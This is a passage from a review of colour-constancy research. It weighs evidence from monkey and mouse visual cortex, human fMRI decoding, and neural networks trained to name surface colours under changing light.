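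More distant colours had a smaller effect. Wachtler and colleagues added three squares, each about as wide as a thumb at arm's length (2 degrees), 4 to 6 degrees from the receptive field. When these squares matched the colour of the central square, the median response fell to 0.88 of its value without them, compared with 0.92 for the human judgements. Squares of the opposite colour had no consistent effect.

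The cells that produced these results may not have been mainly double-opponent, although the results are often taken to support the double-opponent account. Wachtler and colleagues looked for cells that responded strongly to large uniform squares, and they acknowledge that this may have excluded cells that respond to colour edges. According to *Cortical Double-Opponent Cells in Color Perception*, single-opponent cells respond best to broad areas of colour. Influences from beyond the receptive field may therefore partly correct for the light even in cells without the double-opponent layout.

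### Why contrast is not yet constancy

A background can look coloured because of its surface or because of the light. Suppose a square sends (50, 50, 50) and its background sends (60, 50, 30). As in the opening example, the background could be a grey wall under yellowish light, which would make the square bluish, at about (0.42, 0.5, 0.83), or a tan wall under white light, which would make the square grey. A cell that responds only to contrast gives the same response in both cases, so reading that response as "bluish" is correct under the yellowish light and wrong under the white one. Allred and Brainard (2009) point out that local contrast would always be a valid cue to reflectance if only the illuminant ever changed. Neighbouring surfaces also change, which is why constancy is hard.

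A new light changes what reaches the eye from both the square and its surroundings, but the background experiment changed only the surroundings. We can estimate how the cells would respond to a new light if we assume their responses are linear. Let s be the square's surface colour and l the colour shift due to the light. The square's signal becomes s + l, the background shifts by l, and a cell with an index of 0.69 would respond to s + l − 0.69l, or s + 0.31l. Almost a third of the light's effect would remain. In the office experiment of Gegenfurtner and colleagues, people left only about 6% uncorrected.

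Some of that gap probably arose because the coloured background appeared for only half a second, which left little time for the slow part of adaptation. The eight human observers saw equally brief displays and also fell short of an index of 1. V1 may therefore add a fast correction to a slower one that has already happened in the retina, in which case neither would have to be complete on its own.

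The correction in V1 also seems to cover less of the image than the correction in perception. Wachtler and colleagues found that patches affect apparent colour from at least 10 degrees away, but in a few tests, patches at 8 degrees had no measurable effect on V1 cells. They cautioned that they hadn't studied this systematically. A short range would help to explain why Zeki found no constancy in V1. His patches were large, so a V1 cell with its receptive field in the middle of one might have had no other colour within range. V4 cells have much larger suppressive surrounds. Wachtler and colleagues also mention that Zeki's animals were under anaesthesia and that the two studies may have sampled different cells.

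The evidence from V4 is more similar to the evidence from V1 than it first appears. When Wachtler and colleagues compared the responses of all 94 cells, a colour on a bluish background produced a pattern most like that of a less blue colour on grey. This means the cells' tuning shifted towards the background's colour, the same direction that Kusunoki and colleagues found in V4. However, shifting a whole patchwork of colours imitates a new light better than tinting a plain background does, and no one has shown V1 cells passing Zeki's original test.

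### Does perception depend on the comparison in V1?

In *Color contrast processing in human striate cortex* (2007), Kentridge, Heywood and Weiskrantz tested a man who had lost his right V1 to surgery. They showed him pairs of coloured spots on a background whose colour changed gradually across the screen. Most people judge such spots by their contrast with the background around each one, but he judged them by wavelength alone. People with cerebral achromatopsia, who have lost colour vision through damage to the cortex, still judged the spots by contrast.

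This is good evidence that V1 is necessary for contrast to affect colour judgements, but not that the comparison takes place there. V1 supplies most of the input to later visual areas, so removing it would disrupt the comparison even if V4 normally makes it. The achromatopsic observers make that less likely, to the extent that their damage included the human counterpart of V4. The evidence also comes from a single patient, whose operation was in 1973, according to Medical Xpress' *Color contrast is 'seen' by the brain early doors* (2007). In the same article, Heywood suggested that someone without colour contrast might see clothes change colour dramatically with the light. This is a prediction, because the experiment didn't change the light.

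Moutoussis describes work in which damage to V4 impaired colour constancy but not wavelength discrimination in monkeys, as it does in people. A contrast signal from V1 does not seem to be enough for normal constancy without V4.

A recent experiment on lightness, the apparent shade of grey of a surface, also points to V4. Didehvar, Cavanagh and Franken (2025), in *Laminar organization of shadow-discounted lightness signals in area V4*, showed a macaque checkerboards partly in shadow and "paint" versions with the same average luminance in each square but no visible shadow edge. They trained a decoder to predict a square's luminance from V4 activity during the paint boards, then tested it on the shadow boards. Its predictions were higher for the shadow boards, as if the cells had partly discounted the shadow. The effect was detectable in the upper and lower layers of V4 but not in the middle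 layer, which receives input from earlier areas.

Didehvar and colleagues conclude that V4 or a higher area computes the correction, because it did not appear in the input layer, as it should have if V1 had already made it. But this negative result comes from one animal, and an effect in that layer might have been too small to detect. A shadow is also harder to correct for than a change of light over the whole scene, because the visual system has to work out which squares are in shadow. V1 could therefore correct for a uniform light even if correcting for shadows requires V4.

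A corrected response in V1 would not prove that V1 computed the correction, because later areas send signals back to V1. Saeedi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Brightness illusions drive a neuronal response in the primary visual cortex*, report that V1 cells respond to illusory brightness under this kind of top-down influence. In Wachtler and colleagues' data, the effect of the background began early in the response and peaked at around 100 milliseconds, which doesn't rule out feedback.

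### Cells that respond to the background

Wachtler and colleagues also ran control trials in which the background changed colour while the area around the receptive field stayed grey. Eighteen of the 94 cells (19%) responded to the change, after a delay of more than 100 milliseconds. Nothing in their receptive fields had changed, so these responses carried information about the context.

This result could mean that the cells signal the background's colour itself, or that they signal the contrast between the patch and the background. A grey patch is shifted towards yellow relative to a blue background, and often looks slightly yellow against it. If the cells signal contrast, their response alone would not show whether the background had turned blue or the patch had turned yellow.

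A group of such cells could resolve the ambiguity. Suppose two cells have the same colour tuning but the background affects them to different degrees, so that one responds to s − 0.3b and the other to s − 0.9b, where s is the patch's colour and b is the background's. Subtracting the second response from the first gives 0.6b, which no longer depends on the patch. No such subtraction would work if every cell had the same index, but the indices in V1 were widely spread. Franken and Didehvar (2026), in *Population-level reverse correlation reveals context effects on the neural representation of luminance*, also note that context effects in early visual cortex often differ from cell to cell. An uneven correction can therefore leave the background's colour linearly encoded in the population, even if most cells partly discount it. The background's colour is still not enough to determine the light's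 colour, because the background might be a tan wall.

V1 cells show a similar mixture of responses to brightness. Wang and Wang (2016), in *Neurons in primary visual cortex represent distribution of luminance*, varied the range of luminances in a rapid sequence. 13% of V1 cells signalled the mean luminance, and most of the others adjusted their responses to the new range.

Gao and Li (2024), in *Primary visual cortex contributes to color constancy by predicting rather than discounting*, go further and argue that double-opponent cells help to estimate the light. The cells' responses to uniform light cancel out, but because the cells subtract signals, their responses to edges still depend on the light. Between the grey and greenish surfaces, the long- and short-wavelength signals each differ by 25 under white light. Under the yellowish light they differ by 30 and 15, the same 2:1 ratio as the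 light's own 120:60. A system could therefore estimate the light by averaging the differences at edges across a scene, as long as the surfaces differ by about the same amount in each channel on average. This would not work if the cells computed exact ratios, because those would be the same under either light.

Gao and Li tested the idea with a simple model of V1, which filters a photograph, adjusts each filter's output according to the others, and estimates the light's colour from the result. After training on photographs with known lights, the models had a median error of about 1.9 degrees on one standard set, compared with the 15 degrees between the white and yellowish lights in the example. About half of the filters in the main model resembled double-opponent cells, and the rest resembled simple cells, which respond mainly to luminance edges. When Gao and Li trained the model to discount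 the light instead, it didn't develop clear filters.

The model shows that double-opponent filters can carry information about the light, but it is weak evidence that V1 uses them to estimate the light, because a model trained to make that estimate has to encode the information. The discounting task was also a poor stand-in for constancy, since the model only had to predict the average edge strength in a colour-corrected image, not the colour of any surface. The filters' resemblance to real cells has another possible explanation, because Wachtler and colleagues found that colour tuning in V1 also matches an efficient code for the colours of natural scenes.

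## Does V1 also carry information about the light?

V1 probably carries information about the light, alongside a code for surfaces or shapes that changes little when the light changes. The evidence is patchy. In humans it comes from brain scans, which combine signals from many neurons. The most direct recordings from individual cells come from mice, and they concern the light's intensity, not its colour.

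### Surface and light in human brain scans

Bannert and Bartels (2017), in *Invariance of surface color representations across illuminant changes in the human cortex*, tested how well the pattern of activity in each visual area reflected the colour of a surface and how well it reflected the light. They showed people computer-rendered three-dimensional scenes, containing surfaces of different colours, under three different lights. They measured brain activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects the changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity.

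Under constant light, every visual area encoded surface colour. When the light changed, the code for surface colour held up only in V1 and in V4α, a region just in front of the main human V4 area (hV4). V4α also encoded surface colour more strongly, relative to the light, than V1 did. So V1 seems to have a surface code that survives a change of light while still carrying information about the light, a combination that a code made only of ratios would not show.

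However, a code for surface colour can work under a new light without any correction if the surfaces differ enough. Suppose a reddish surface reflects (0.6, 0.3, 0.3) and a greenish one (0.3, 0.5, 0.3). Under the white light of the earlier examples, a cell that computes L − M gives 30 for the first and −20 for the second, so a threshold of 5 separates them. Under the yellowish light the responses become 42 and −14, and the same threshold works. In Bannert and Bartels's scenes, uncorrected signals probably weren't enough, because the other visual areas also encoded surface colour, but their codes did not carry over to a new light.

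Albers, Baumgartner and Gegenfurtner (2022), in *Color Constant Representations in Early Visual Cortex*, avoided this problem by keeping the raw signal from the surface constant. They scanned 19 people and trained a classifier to distinguish the activity for blue patches from the activity for yellow patches under neutral light. They then tested it on grey patches, which looked yellow under a simulated bluish light and blue under a yellowish one. The classifier distinguished these two cases in V1, V3 and V4. The patch's raw colour can't explain the result, because it was the same in both cases. Nor can the raw colour of the surroundings, because a bluish surround should have pushed the classifier towards "blue" when the patch looked yellow. Contrast between the patch and its surroundings could explain it, as it could in the single-cell recordings, so V1 might still respond in the same way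 to a bluish light and a blue wall.

The evidence that V1 encodes the light has a similar problem. A change of light usually tints the whole image, so a decoder can often identify the light from the average raw colour. This shows that V1 encodes the light only in the weak sense that the retina does. A stricter test would compare grey walls under yellowish light with tan walls under white light, matched so that both produce the same signals in the eye and only other parts of the scene, such as highlights, could reveal the difference.

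Bannert and Bartels also found that a change to the scenes affected some people's constancy more than others', and that these individual effects correlated with how hV4 encoded the light. They take this as neural evidence for the equivalent illuminant model, in which an observer corrects for an assumed light that may be wrong. The correlation is better evidence than decoding alone because it connects a signal about the light to how well people correct for it. But an incomplete correction could also produce a correlation, because any trace of the light left in the surface signal would make the light easier to decode and distort the surface colours people see.

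### What brain scans can miss

The smallest unit in an fMRI scan is the voxel, a block of tissue typically two or three millimetres across that holds hundreds of thousands of neurons or more. Suppose half the neurons in a voxel fire 10 times a second under a yellowish light and twice a second under a bluish one, and the other half do the reverse. Every neuron distinguishes the two lights, but the average across the voxel is 6 times a second under both. As *Representation of color, form, and their conjunction* points out, a decoder can tell the lights apart only if neurons with different preferences are spread unevenly between voxels.

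A failure to decode is therefore weak evidence that information is absent. Bannert and Bartels found no surface code that held across lights in the areas between V1 and V4α, but Albers and colleagues, using different images, found signs of one in V3. Positive results can also be unreliable. An earlier experiment had reported joint coding of colour and orientation in V4, but *Representation of color, form, and their conjunction* found only weak evidence of it there, and that evidence did not replicate.

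The review *The physiology and psychophysics of the color-form relationship* warns that when decoding succeeds, it can be hard to tell what the classifier has picked up. In later work, which the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics describes in *The colors we perceive follow consistent brain codes in all humans*, Bannert and Bartels found that each colour produces its own map of activity across the visual field within every visual area, and that these maps are similar from person to person. A classifier could therefore tell colours apart by a broad bias, such as slightly more activity for blue in one part of the map, without detecting any differences in how neighbouring neurons respond to colour.

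fMRI is also too slow to separate V1's own computations from feedback, since blood oxygen changes over seconds while signals pass between visual areas in a fraction of a second. *The Constructive Nature of Color Vision and Its Neural Basis* (2017), a dissertation that includes the experiment with three lights, reports that prior knowledge about colour also changes activity in V1. That knowledge presumably reaches V1 from elsewhere in the brain. Feedback from V4α might even explain why V1 and V4α share a stable surface code that the areas between them seem to lack, though no one has tested this.

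### Light level in mouse V1

Recordings from single cells avoid the problem of pooling. *Luminance invariant encoding in primary visual cortex* reports that V1's responses to visual patterns in mice stay much the same between night-time and daytime light levels, although the signals in the thalamus change. V1 might filter out the light level or keep it in a form that doesn't disturb the rest of the code. O'Shea, Wei and Priebe (2026) investigated which of these happens in *Independent Encoding of Orientation and Mean Luminance by Mouse Visual Cortex*.

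The experimenters used mice whose neurons contain a protein that glows more brightly when the neuron is active, and filmed about 1,200 V1 cells at a time through a microscope. The mice saw striped patterns called gratings at six orientations, first on a very dim screen and then on a bright one. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the two light levels, but by any of them the bright screen was thousands of times brighter. The screen used a single green light, and the experimenters chose a part of V1 whose rod and cone inputs have similar colour sensitivity, so the switch from rods in dim light to cones in bright light changed the colour signal as little as possible.

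A linear decoder then identified the light level from the cells' responses to the same grating, with a mean d′ of 4.33 across 10 mice and 21,792 cells. d′ is the distance between the average responses in the two conditions, divided by the trial-to-trial spread. If the responses follow bell curves of equal width, the decoder would be correct about 98% of the time. Its d′ was nearly as high for natural films (4.18), and was higher for high-contrast gratings (5.1) than for low-contrast ones (3.6).

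O'Shea and colleagues measured each response as a percentage change from the cell's activity just before the grating appeared. This would largely have removed any steady signal about the light that was present with or without a grating. They therefore decoded a difference in how the cells responded to the gratings.

The simplest explanation for such a difference is a common gain, where bright light multiplies every cell's response by the same number. The retina's output cells fire more in bright light, and this might carry over to V1. If two cells respond with (4, 2) in dim light and (8, 4) in bright light, dividing each pair by its larger number gives (1, 0.5) both times, and the information about the light disappears. When O'Shea and colleagues applied this kind of correction to the real data, the decoder kept 95% of its d′ on average. Some cells responded more in bright light, some less,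 and some about the same. The result rules out a single common multiplier, but not multipliers that differ from cell to cell.

### Orientation and light on separate axes

O'Shea and colleagues tested whether the light signal interferes with the code for orientation by comparing two directions in the space of all the cells' responses. One direction lists how much each cell's average response changes when the grating turns by 45 degrees, and the other lists how much it changes when the light goes from dim to bright. They scaled both lists to length 1, multiplied them cell by cell and added up the products. The result, called the dot product, is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 or −1 for parallel ones. The mean dot product was 0.08, an angle of about 85 degrees, with a standard deviation of 0.20.

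However, the directions for orientation and spatial frequency (how closely spaced the stripes are) were not orthogonal, and neither were those for spatial frequency and flicker rate. The orientation that a mouse V1 cell responds to most strongly can change with the spacing of the stripes, so orientation and spatial frequency affect the cells in related ways.

Nearly right angles are expected by default in a large population, so this result need not reflect a special mechanism in V1 for separating out the light. Two random directions in n dimensions have an average dot product of 0, with a typical size of about 1/√n. With 1,200 cells that is about 0.03, so 95% of random pairs would be roughly 87 to 93 degrees apart. O'Shea and colleagues interpret their own result in a similar way. In their "random encoding" model, how much a cell responds to a change of light is unrelated to how much it responds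 to a change of orientation, and this produces the right angle without any dedicated mechanism.

The measured directions are less reliably orthogonal than random directions in 1,200 dimensions would be. The standard deviation of 0.20 is what random directions would give in only about 25 dimensions. One likely reason is that some cells respond strongly to everything and dominate both directions. Of the 10% of cells that changed most with orientation, 34% were also among the 10% that changed most with light, compared with about 10% if the two were independent. The two signals therefore don't come from separate groups of cells. The directions can still be orthogonal, because the shared cells' contributions to the dot product can cancel. If one cell changes by +5 with orientation and +5 with light, and another changes by +5 and −5, both cells carry both signals, but the dot product is 25 − 25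 = 0.

Noise can also make directions look orthogonal, because two lists of random errors are usually unrelated. If noise were the main cause, the populations with the weakest orientation signals should have had the most orthogonal directions. O'Shea and colleagues found the opposite, with a correlation of −0.39 between how well a population encoded orientation and how far its two directions were from a right angle.

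Even when the dot product between the light and orientation directions is small, a change of light can shift activity along the orientation direction. Suppose the change of light moves the population's activity by 10 units and a 45-degree turn moves it by 5. With a dot product of 0.08, the light adds 0.8 units along the orientation direction, or 16% of the effect of the turn. With a dot product of 0.28, one standard deviation above the mean, it adds 2.8 units, more than half the effect of the turn. A decoder can reduce this error by using a direction that the light affects less, instead of the orientation direction itself.

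### Dim first, bright second

The biggest weakness of the mouse experiment is that the mice always saw the dim screen before the bright one, so the effect of the light is hard to separate from that of anything else that changed during the session. O'Shea and colleagues do not discuss this. They probably chose this order because eyes adapt more slowly to the dark than to the light. The mice spent 30 minutes adapting to the dim screen and 10 to the bright one.

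Responses in mouse visual cortex change over such periods. Deitch, Rubin and Ziv (2021), in *Representational drift in the mouse visual cortex*, report that cells' activity rates and tuning shift gradually over minutes to days. Liu and Vinck (2022), in *Disentangling Fast Representational Drift in Mouse Visual Cortex*, found that responses to the same stimulus in different blocks of a session drift apart within minutes, in directions orthogonal to those that encode the stimulus. Changes in the animal's state also contribute. *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift* attributes a significant part of the apparent drift in one large set of mouse recordings to changes in behaviour. A mouse that has just spent half an hour in near-darkness may be less alert than it is later.

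A decoder that had learned only to tell the first part of the session from the second could therefore give much the same results. It could score well, its direction could be orthogonal to orientation, and correcting for a common gain would not remove a drift that affected each cell differently. O'Shea and colleagues tested their decoder on held-out trials, but those trials came from the same two blocks, so the test can't distinguish an effect of light from one of elapsed time. Returning to the dim screen for a third block would have separated the two explanations. The activity should return to its first pattern if the decoder depends on the light, and move further from that pattern if it depends on elapsed time.

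Drift is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Asymmetric distribution of color-opponent response types across mouse visual cortex* found that dimmer surroundings greatly weaken colour encoding in mouse V1, as vision shifts from cones to rods. Light level therefore affects these cells' responses, and with coloured images V1 could carry even more information about it than O'Shea and colleagues allowed for. But no one can say how much of the d′ of 4.33 comes from the light.

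Inferring from light level to the colour of the light is also a large step, because a brain might well track the change from moonlight to daylight but lose the change from direct sunlight to shade. Going from moonlight to daylight multiplies the signal in every channel by a factor of thousands and brings different receptors into use. Going from sunlight to shade is a much smaller change, in the balance between the channels, and the same cones work throughout.

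### Patch and background in the same cells

The monkey recordings described earlier, in which coloured squares appeared on grey or coloured backgrounds, are closer to the colour of the light. Movellan, Wachtler and colleagues, in *Morton-Style Factorial Coding of Color in Primary Visual Cortex*, reanalysed 20 of those 94 cells, which they chose mainly because the background had the strongest effect on them. They counted each cell's spikes (the electrical pulses that neurons send) in a tenth of a second, and asked whether the square and the background had separable effects on the probability of each count. In their model,

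P(n | s, b) ∝ f(n, s) × g(n, b)

where n is the number of spikes, s is the colour of the square and b is the colour of the background. One factor depends only on the square and the other only on the background.

For example, suppose a cell can produce 0, 1 or 2 spikes. A blue square gives these counts relative probabilities, or weights, of (1, 2, 4), and a green square gives them (4, 2, 1). A grey background leaves the weights unchanged, while a bluish one multiplies them by (4, 2, 1). On the bluish background, the blue square's weights become (4, 4, 4) and its average response falls by 30%, from 1.43 spikes to 1. The green square's weights become (16, 4, 1) and its average halves, from 0.57 to 0.29. The background multiplies both squares' weights by the same factors, but this shows only in the full set of probabilities, because the two averages fall by different proportions.

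Only 5 of the 20 cells departed significantly from this model, whereas 80% departed from a version that added the two factors instead of multiplying them. A simplified form of the multiplying model failed for 4 cells. These results suggest that most of the cells followed the multiplying rule closely enough for the test not to detect a departure. Movellan and colleagues argue that even 4 failures are compatible with all 20 cells following the rule, since the test would be expected to reject one by chance. This is generous, because 4 or more false rejections out of 20 would happen less than 2% of the time.

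Separable influence is a different property from the right angles in mouse V1. Movellan and colleagues call the code "factorial" because the probabilities multiply within one cell. They don't mean that a population has separate directions for the square and the background. A single cell produces only one spike count, and an intermediate count could come from a blue square on a bluish background or from some other pair. Separable influence does make it easier for a group of cells to represent both, because the background affects each cell by the same rule whatever the square's colour. A later stage therefore wouldn't need a different correction for every square.

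V4 cells also carry information about lighting, though in one study it was more mixed with information about shape. Arcizet, Jouffrais and Girard (2009), in *Coding of shape from shading in area V4 of the macaque monkey*, showed two monkeys pictures of lumpy spheres lit from above, below, the left or the right. Of 119 cells, 45% responded differently to different shapes and 55% to different light directions. In 38%, the effect of shape depended on the light direction. Cells that were more selective for shape also tended to be more selective for light direction (correlation 0.57), and Arcizet and colleagues suggest that V4 may use the direction of the light to work out shape. But moving the light also moves the bright and dark areas in the picture, so a cell that responded only to those areas would appear to encode both shape and light direction.

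### What this does to the dispute

Scans of human V1 suggest that one area can carry both a stable surface code and a signal about the light, which the old argument about colour constancy tends to treat as rival hypotheses. Mouse recordings suggest that the same is true of orientation and light level. Finding a signal about the light in V1 doesn't prove Helmholtz right, though, because the brain has other uses for it, such as judging the time of day.

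V1 might also encode the light without later areas using that information. In a different experiment on mouse V1, researchers found a stable representation of a film clip in the activity of the whole population, but did not know whether later areas used it (Medical Xpress, 2021).

The geometry gives a hint about what the light signal could be for. In the code (s + b, b) from the bird example, where a later stage needs b to correct the first number, a change in s moves the activity along (1, 0) and a change in b moves it along (1, 1), at 45 degrees to the first direction. If surface colour and the light were close to orthogonal in V1, a later area could read the surface directly and would have little need for the light signal. An earlier stage might still have used information about the light to produce that surface code, but decoding from V1 alone could not show whether it had.

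## What happens inside a network trained to see stable colours?

A network trained to name surface colours under changing light learns to correct for the light by comparing an object with its surroundings. Researchers can establish this more firmly for a network than for a brain, because they can record every unit and test the network on thousands of images that could never occur in nature. They know much less about whether the colour of the light stays encoded in the network.

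### Naming 1,600 colours

Flachot, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022), in *Deep neural models for color classification and color constancy*, trained networks on images of a computer-rendered room with an object floating in it. The object had one of 1,600 surface colours from the Munsell system, a standard set of colour chips ordered by hue, lightness and strength of colour. The network had to identify the chip. Each chip appeared once under each of 279 natural lights, which made 446,400 images. The walls, the floor and six coloured patches on the back wall had the same reflectances in every image.

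The object's raw colour is not enough to solve this task. In a colour space where equal distances correspond to roughly equal perceived differences, neighbouring chips are typically 7.3 units apart. The lights varied with a standard deviation of 8.55 units, so a change of light could easily give one chip the raw colour of another.

The main network, DeepCC, has three convolutional layers, whose units each respond to a small part of the image. These are followed by two layers of 250 units, each taking input from the whole image, and an output head. A control network, Deep65, had the same design but was trained with only one light, a standard daylight. On new images of the kind each network was trained on, DeepCC identified the exact chip 76% of the time and Deep65 86%. Chance was 0.06%.

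Flachot and colleagues then tested both networks under four new lights: yellowish, bluish, greenish and reddish. DeepCC's median accuracy across chips was 80%, and Deep65's was 0%. They also calculated a constancy index, using the formula that counts any error as a failure of constancy. DeepCC's median index was 1. Deep65's was negative for most images, so its answers were further from the right chip than if it had matched the raw colour. DeepCC's correction also depended on the lights used in training. Its average index was 0.86 under the yellowish light, which resembled many of the training lights, and 0.64 under the reddish one, which resembled them least.

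### An object under the wrong light

To find out how DeepCC corrected for the light, Flachot and colleagues cut the object out of a scene under one of the four coloured lights and pasted it, with its pixels unchanged, into the same room under standard daylight. DeepCC's median accuracy fell to 0% and its median constancy index to −0.46. Its median error was 11.4 units, almost the same as Deep65's on these images (11.3) and not far from the 9.4 units expected of an observer who identifies the raw colour perfectly but does not correct for the light.

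With 1,600 chips to choose from, even a modest shift in the network's answers can reduce accuracy to zero. For the typical chip, 65% of DeepCC's answers were still within one step of the right one on each of Munsell's three scales. The network had treated the tint of the light as part of the surface's colour. In the opening example, a grey surface under yellowish light sends (60, 50, 30). In a room that is clearly under white light, the sensible name for that signal is tan.

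Let s be the colour of the surface, l₁ the colour shift that the light causes at the object, and l₂ the shift it causes in the background. A network that corrects by comparison gives an output of roughly

s + l₁ − l₂

In an ordinary scene the two shifts, l₁ and l₂, are equal, so the output is s. In the pasted scene l₂ is 0, so the output is s + l₁. A network that ignored the background would output s + l₁ in both scenes. DeepCC's answers are stable because its response to the background cancels the effect of the light on the object, a correction that requires the network to be sensitive to the light.

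The same reasoning complicates a natural test for spurious cues, which is to change the background and see whether the answer changes. Moving a bird from land to water doesn't change the shape of its feet, so a bird classifier that changes its answer is probably relying on the background. DeepCC also changes its answer when only the background changes, but this is a sign that it corrects properly, because the background in the colour task carries information about how the light has distorted the object's signal.

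Milder changes to the room had smaller effects. When the experimenters removed the six patches from the back wall, median accuracy fell to 40% and the index to 0.62. When they kept the patches but gave them the colours they would have under standard daylight, accuracy fell to 25% and the index to about 0.22. Both measures fell further with misleading patches than with no patches, as expected if the network uses the patches to estimate the lighting. The ten copies of DeepCC, trained from different random starting points, depended on the patches to different degrees. Removing them reduced one copy's accuracy by 20% and another's by 60%.

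How such a comparison can work is easier to see in a much smaller network, described by Stanikūnas and Vaitkevičius (2000) in *Neural Network for Color Constancy*. It had six inputs, three receptor signals from a test patch and three from its background, and could not learn the task without the background signals. When a coloured background replaced the usual neutral one, the network's output for a patch of the same colour as the background was neutral. Its weights gave patch and background signals opposite effects on the hidden units, so those units computed something like a difference. Flachot and colleagues say that the exact mechanism in their networks remains unclear.

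Constancy doesn't require adaptation, since DeepCC achieves it while processing each image separately, with no way to adjust its sensitivity over time. Flachot and colleagues therefore suggest that the main role of adaptation in people may be to keep signals within a usable range. But DeepCC's success is weak evidence that people achieve constancy without adaptation, especially since people keep much of their constancy when they see a single patch on a black background.

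### Better than dividing by the true light?

DeepCC seemed to do better than a correction based on the true colour of the light. Flachot and colleagues divided every pixel by that colour, following von Kries's rule, and compared the object's corrected colour with its colour under standard daylight. The median constancy index was 0.65, while DeepCC's was 1. One reason may be that light bouncing off the walls changes the illumination from place to place, so a single correction for the whole image can't be exact. DeepCC could learn to correct each part of the image differently.

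However, the comparison favours the network. DeepCC has to pick a chip, so an answer that is nearly right becomes exactly right, while the von Kries calculation can give a colour that falls between chips. The von Kries calculation's median error was 2.9 units, less than half the usual distance between neighbouring chips, so rounding to the nearest chip would often have given the right answer and an index of 1.

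Four other networks, including three much larger standard designs, did at least as well as DeepCC. They hardly used the patches on the back wall, but their median accuracy also fell to 0% when the object and the background were under different lights. However, they organised colours differently inside. Flachot and colleagues measured how similar a network's activity was for each pair of chips, used these similarities to map the chips in three dimensions, and rotated and scaled the map to fit the Munsell system. The best-fitting layer of DeepCC explained 91% of the variation in the chips' positions, while no layer of any other network explained more than 53%. Networks can therefore behave similarly while representing colours quite differently.

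### The missing probe

Flachot and colleagues looked for constancy inside DeepCC by training a linear probe on each of its five layers to identify the chip. The probes' constancy index rose almost steadily from the first layer to the last. Removing the patches did not significantly change the index in the first two layers but lowered it from the third layer onward.

All five probes predict the surface colour rather than the light. A rising index shows that the surface colour becomes easier to read under different lights. This could happen because the network gradually discards information about the light, or because it moves that information into directions that don't interfere with the surface colour. To tell which, someone would have to train another probe on each layer to predict the colour of the light, and test it on lights it had not seen. The images suit this test well because every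 chip appeared under every light, so the probe could not guess the light from the chip.

If the light probe did well on the early layers but no better than chance on the last, the last layer would no longer linearly encode the light. If nonlinear probes failed too, the network would probably have discarded that information. A code made of ratios would give this result and would be enough to name the surface in this room. The walls always have the same reflectance, so dividing the object's signal by a wall's gives the surface colour multiplied by a fixed factor, which the network could learn.

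If the light probe stayed accurate up to the last layer, the network would have kept the information, but the probe could not show whether the head used it. A light probe that did better on a middle layer than on the raw pixels would be more informative, because it would suggest that the network had estimated the colour of the light from less direct evidence, much as Helmholtz thought people do. DeepCC's images are unlikely to produce that result, because the colour of a wall already reveals the light almost perfectly. The experimenters would need to vary the walls' reflectances from image to image.

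In *Self-Supervised Learning of Color Constancy*, Ernst, López and colleagues (2024) probed a different network for both variables. They rendered 50 cubes that differed only in hue, each on a grey floor under eight spotlights whose colours and brightness changed with every frame. Without using labels for the cubes, they trained the network to give similar representations to successive frames, which showed the same cube under different lights, and different representations to other images. This rewards the network for ignoring the light. In deeper layers, the probe for the cube was generally more accurate and the probe for the spotlights less accurate. In the final representation, the spotlight probe did far worse than one trained on the raw pixels.

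Ernst and colleagues also report that the spotlight probe's accuracy never fell below 50%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. They argue that the network must therefore use the lighting as context to infer the cube's colour. But random guessing is the wrong baseline, because each spotlight was off half the time. The 12.5% appears to come from eight possible states for each spotlight (seven colours or off). If the score counts each spotlight separately, as this figure implies, a probe that always predicted "off" would be right about 50% of the time without using the image. A score near 50% in the last layer would therefore be little evidence that any information about the light remains, though the fall in accuracy with depth is good evidence that the network removes some of it.

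Their experiment also shows why the steady rise in DeepCC is hard to interpret. A linear classifier trained directly on the pixels could identify the cubes well above chance. It had learned opposite colour weights on either side of the edge between the cube and the floor, so it was subtracting the floor's colour from the cube's. Each of Flachot and colleagues' probes took input from every unit in a layer, so it could also compare different parts of the image. A good score from an early layer may therefore include some correction that the probe made itself.

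### Constancy without an estimate of the light?

*Human-aligned evaluation of a pixel-wise DNN color constancy model* argues that human colour constancy can arise without an explicit estimate of the light. Its network predicts the surface colour at every pixel of an image and has no output for the light. Heidari-Gorji, Gil Rodriguez and Gegenfurtner compared the network with people in virtual-reality headsets, who looked for a grey toy lizard they had seen under neutral light. After the light changed, they chose from five lizards, ranging from one with the same surface colour as the original to one that sent the eye the same signal as the original had. The researchers then removed one cue at a time by adjusting the scene so that the cue no longer revealed the light. They had tuned the network on the ordinary scenes but not on the altered ones.

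The table shows the percentage-point change in the constancy index for the indoor scene. The last column is for Shades of Grey, a simple algorithm that estimates the light from a weighted average of the image and then corrects for it.

| Change to the scene | People | Network | Shades of Grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed colour directly around the lizard | −23.8 | −17.0 | −15.7 |
| Bright object that stays neutral | −8.0 | −0.1 | −5.0 |
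| Added objects that oppose the light's colour | −23.3 | −37.1 | −79.5 |
| Existing surfaces recoloured to oppose the light | −75.7 | −87.1 | −87.0 |

The network failed in much the same conditions as people did. The match was looser outdoors, mainly because the added objects lowered the network's constancy by 64 points and people's by only 14. In a second experiment, fixing the colour around the lizard reduced people's constancy only when that colour was roughly opposite to the light's, but it reduced the network's about equally either way.

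Heidari-Gorji and colleagues suggest that recolouring the surfaces reduces colour constancy in people and the network because both depend on relationships between surfaces, whereas a system that estimates the light might still be able to use unchanged parts of the scene. But Shades of Grey does estimate the light, and recolouring reduced its constancy almost exactly as much as the network's. Across all the indoor conditions, the constancy index for Shades of Grey correlated with people's at 0.76, compared with 0.79 for the network. The network's advantage was much larger outdoors, at 0.68 to 0.35. This shows that the network uses better cues than Shades of Grey, but the network could still be estimating the light.

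Whether the claim is right also depends on what "explicit" means. If it means only that no one trained the network to output the light, the claim is true of this network but explains little about how the network works. According to *Unsupervised learning predicts human perception and misperception of gloss*, neuroscientists generally call information explicit when a linear readout can recover it. In that sense, the hidden layers could contain an explicit estimate of the light even though the output doesn't. Heidari-Gorji and colleagues did not probe the hidden layers for the light, and they leave the question of what the network computes to future interpretability work.

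Some late layers probably do encode the colour of the light, at least in a form that a nonlinear probe could decode, because skip connections carry activity from early layers directly to late ones. A late layer can therefore receive something close to the raw signal while producing the surface colour, and the colour of the light can be worked out from the two together. But this information could be a by-product of the correction and play no part in producing it.

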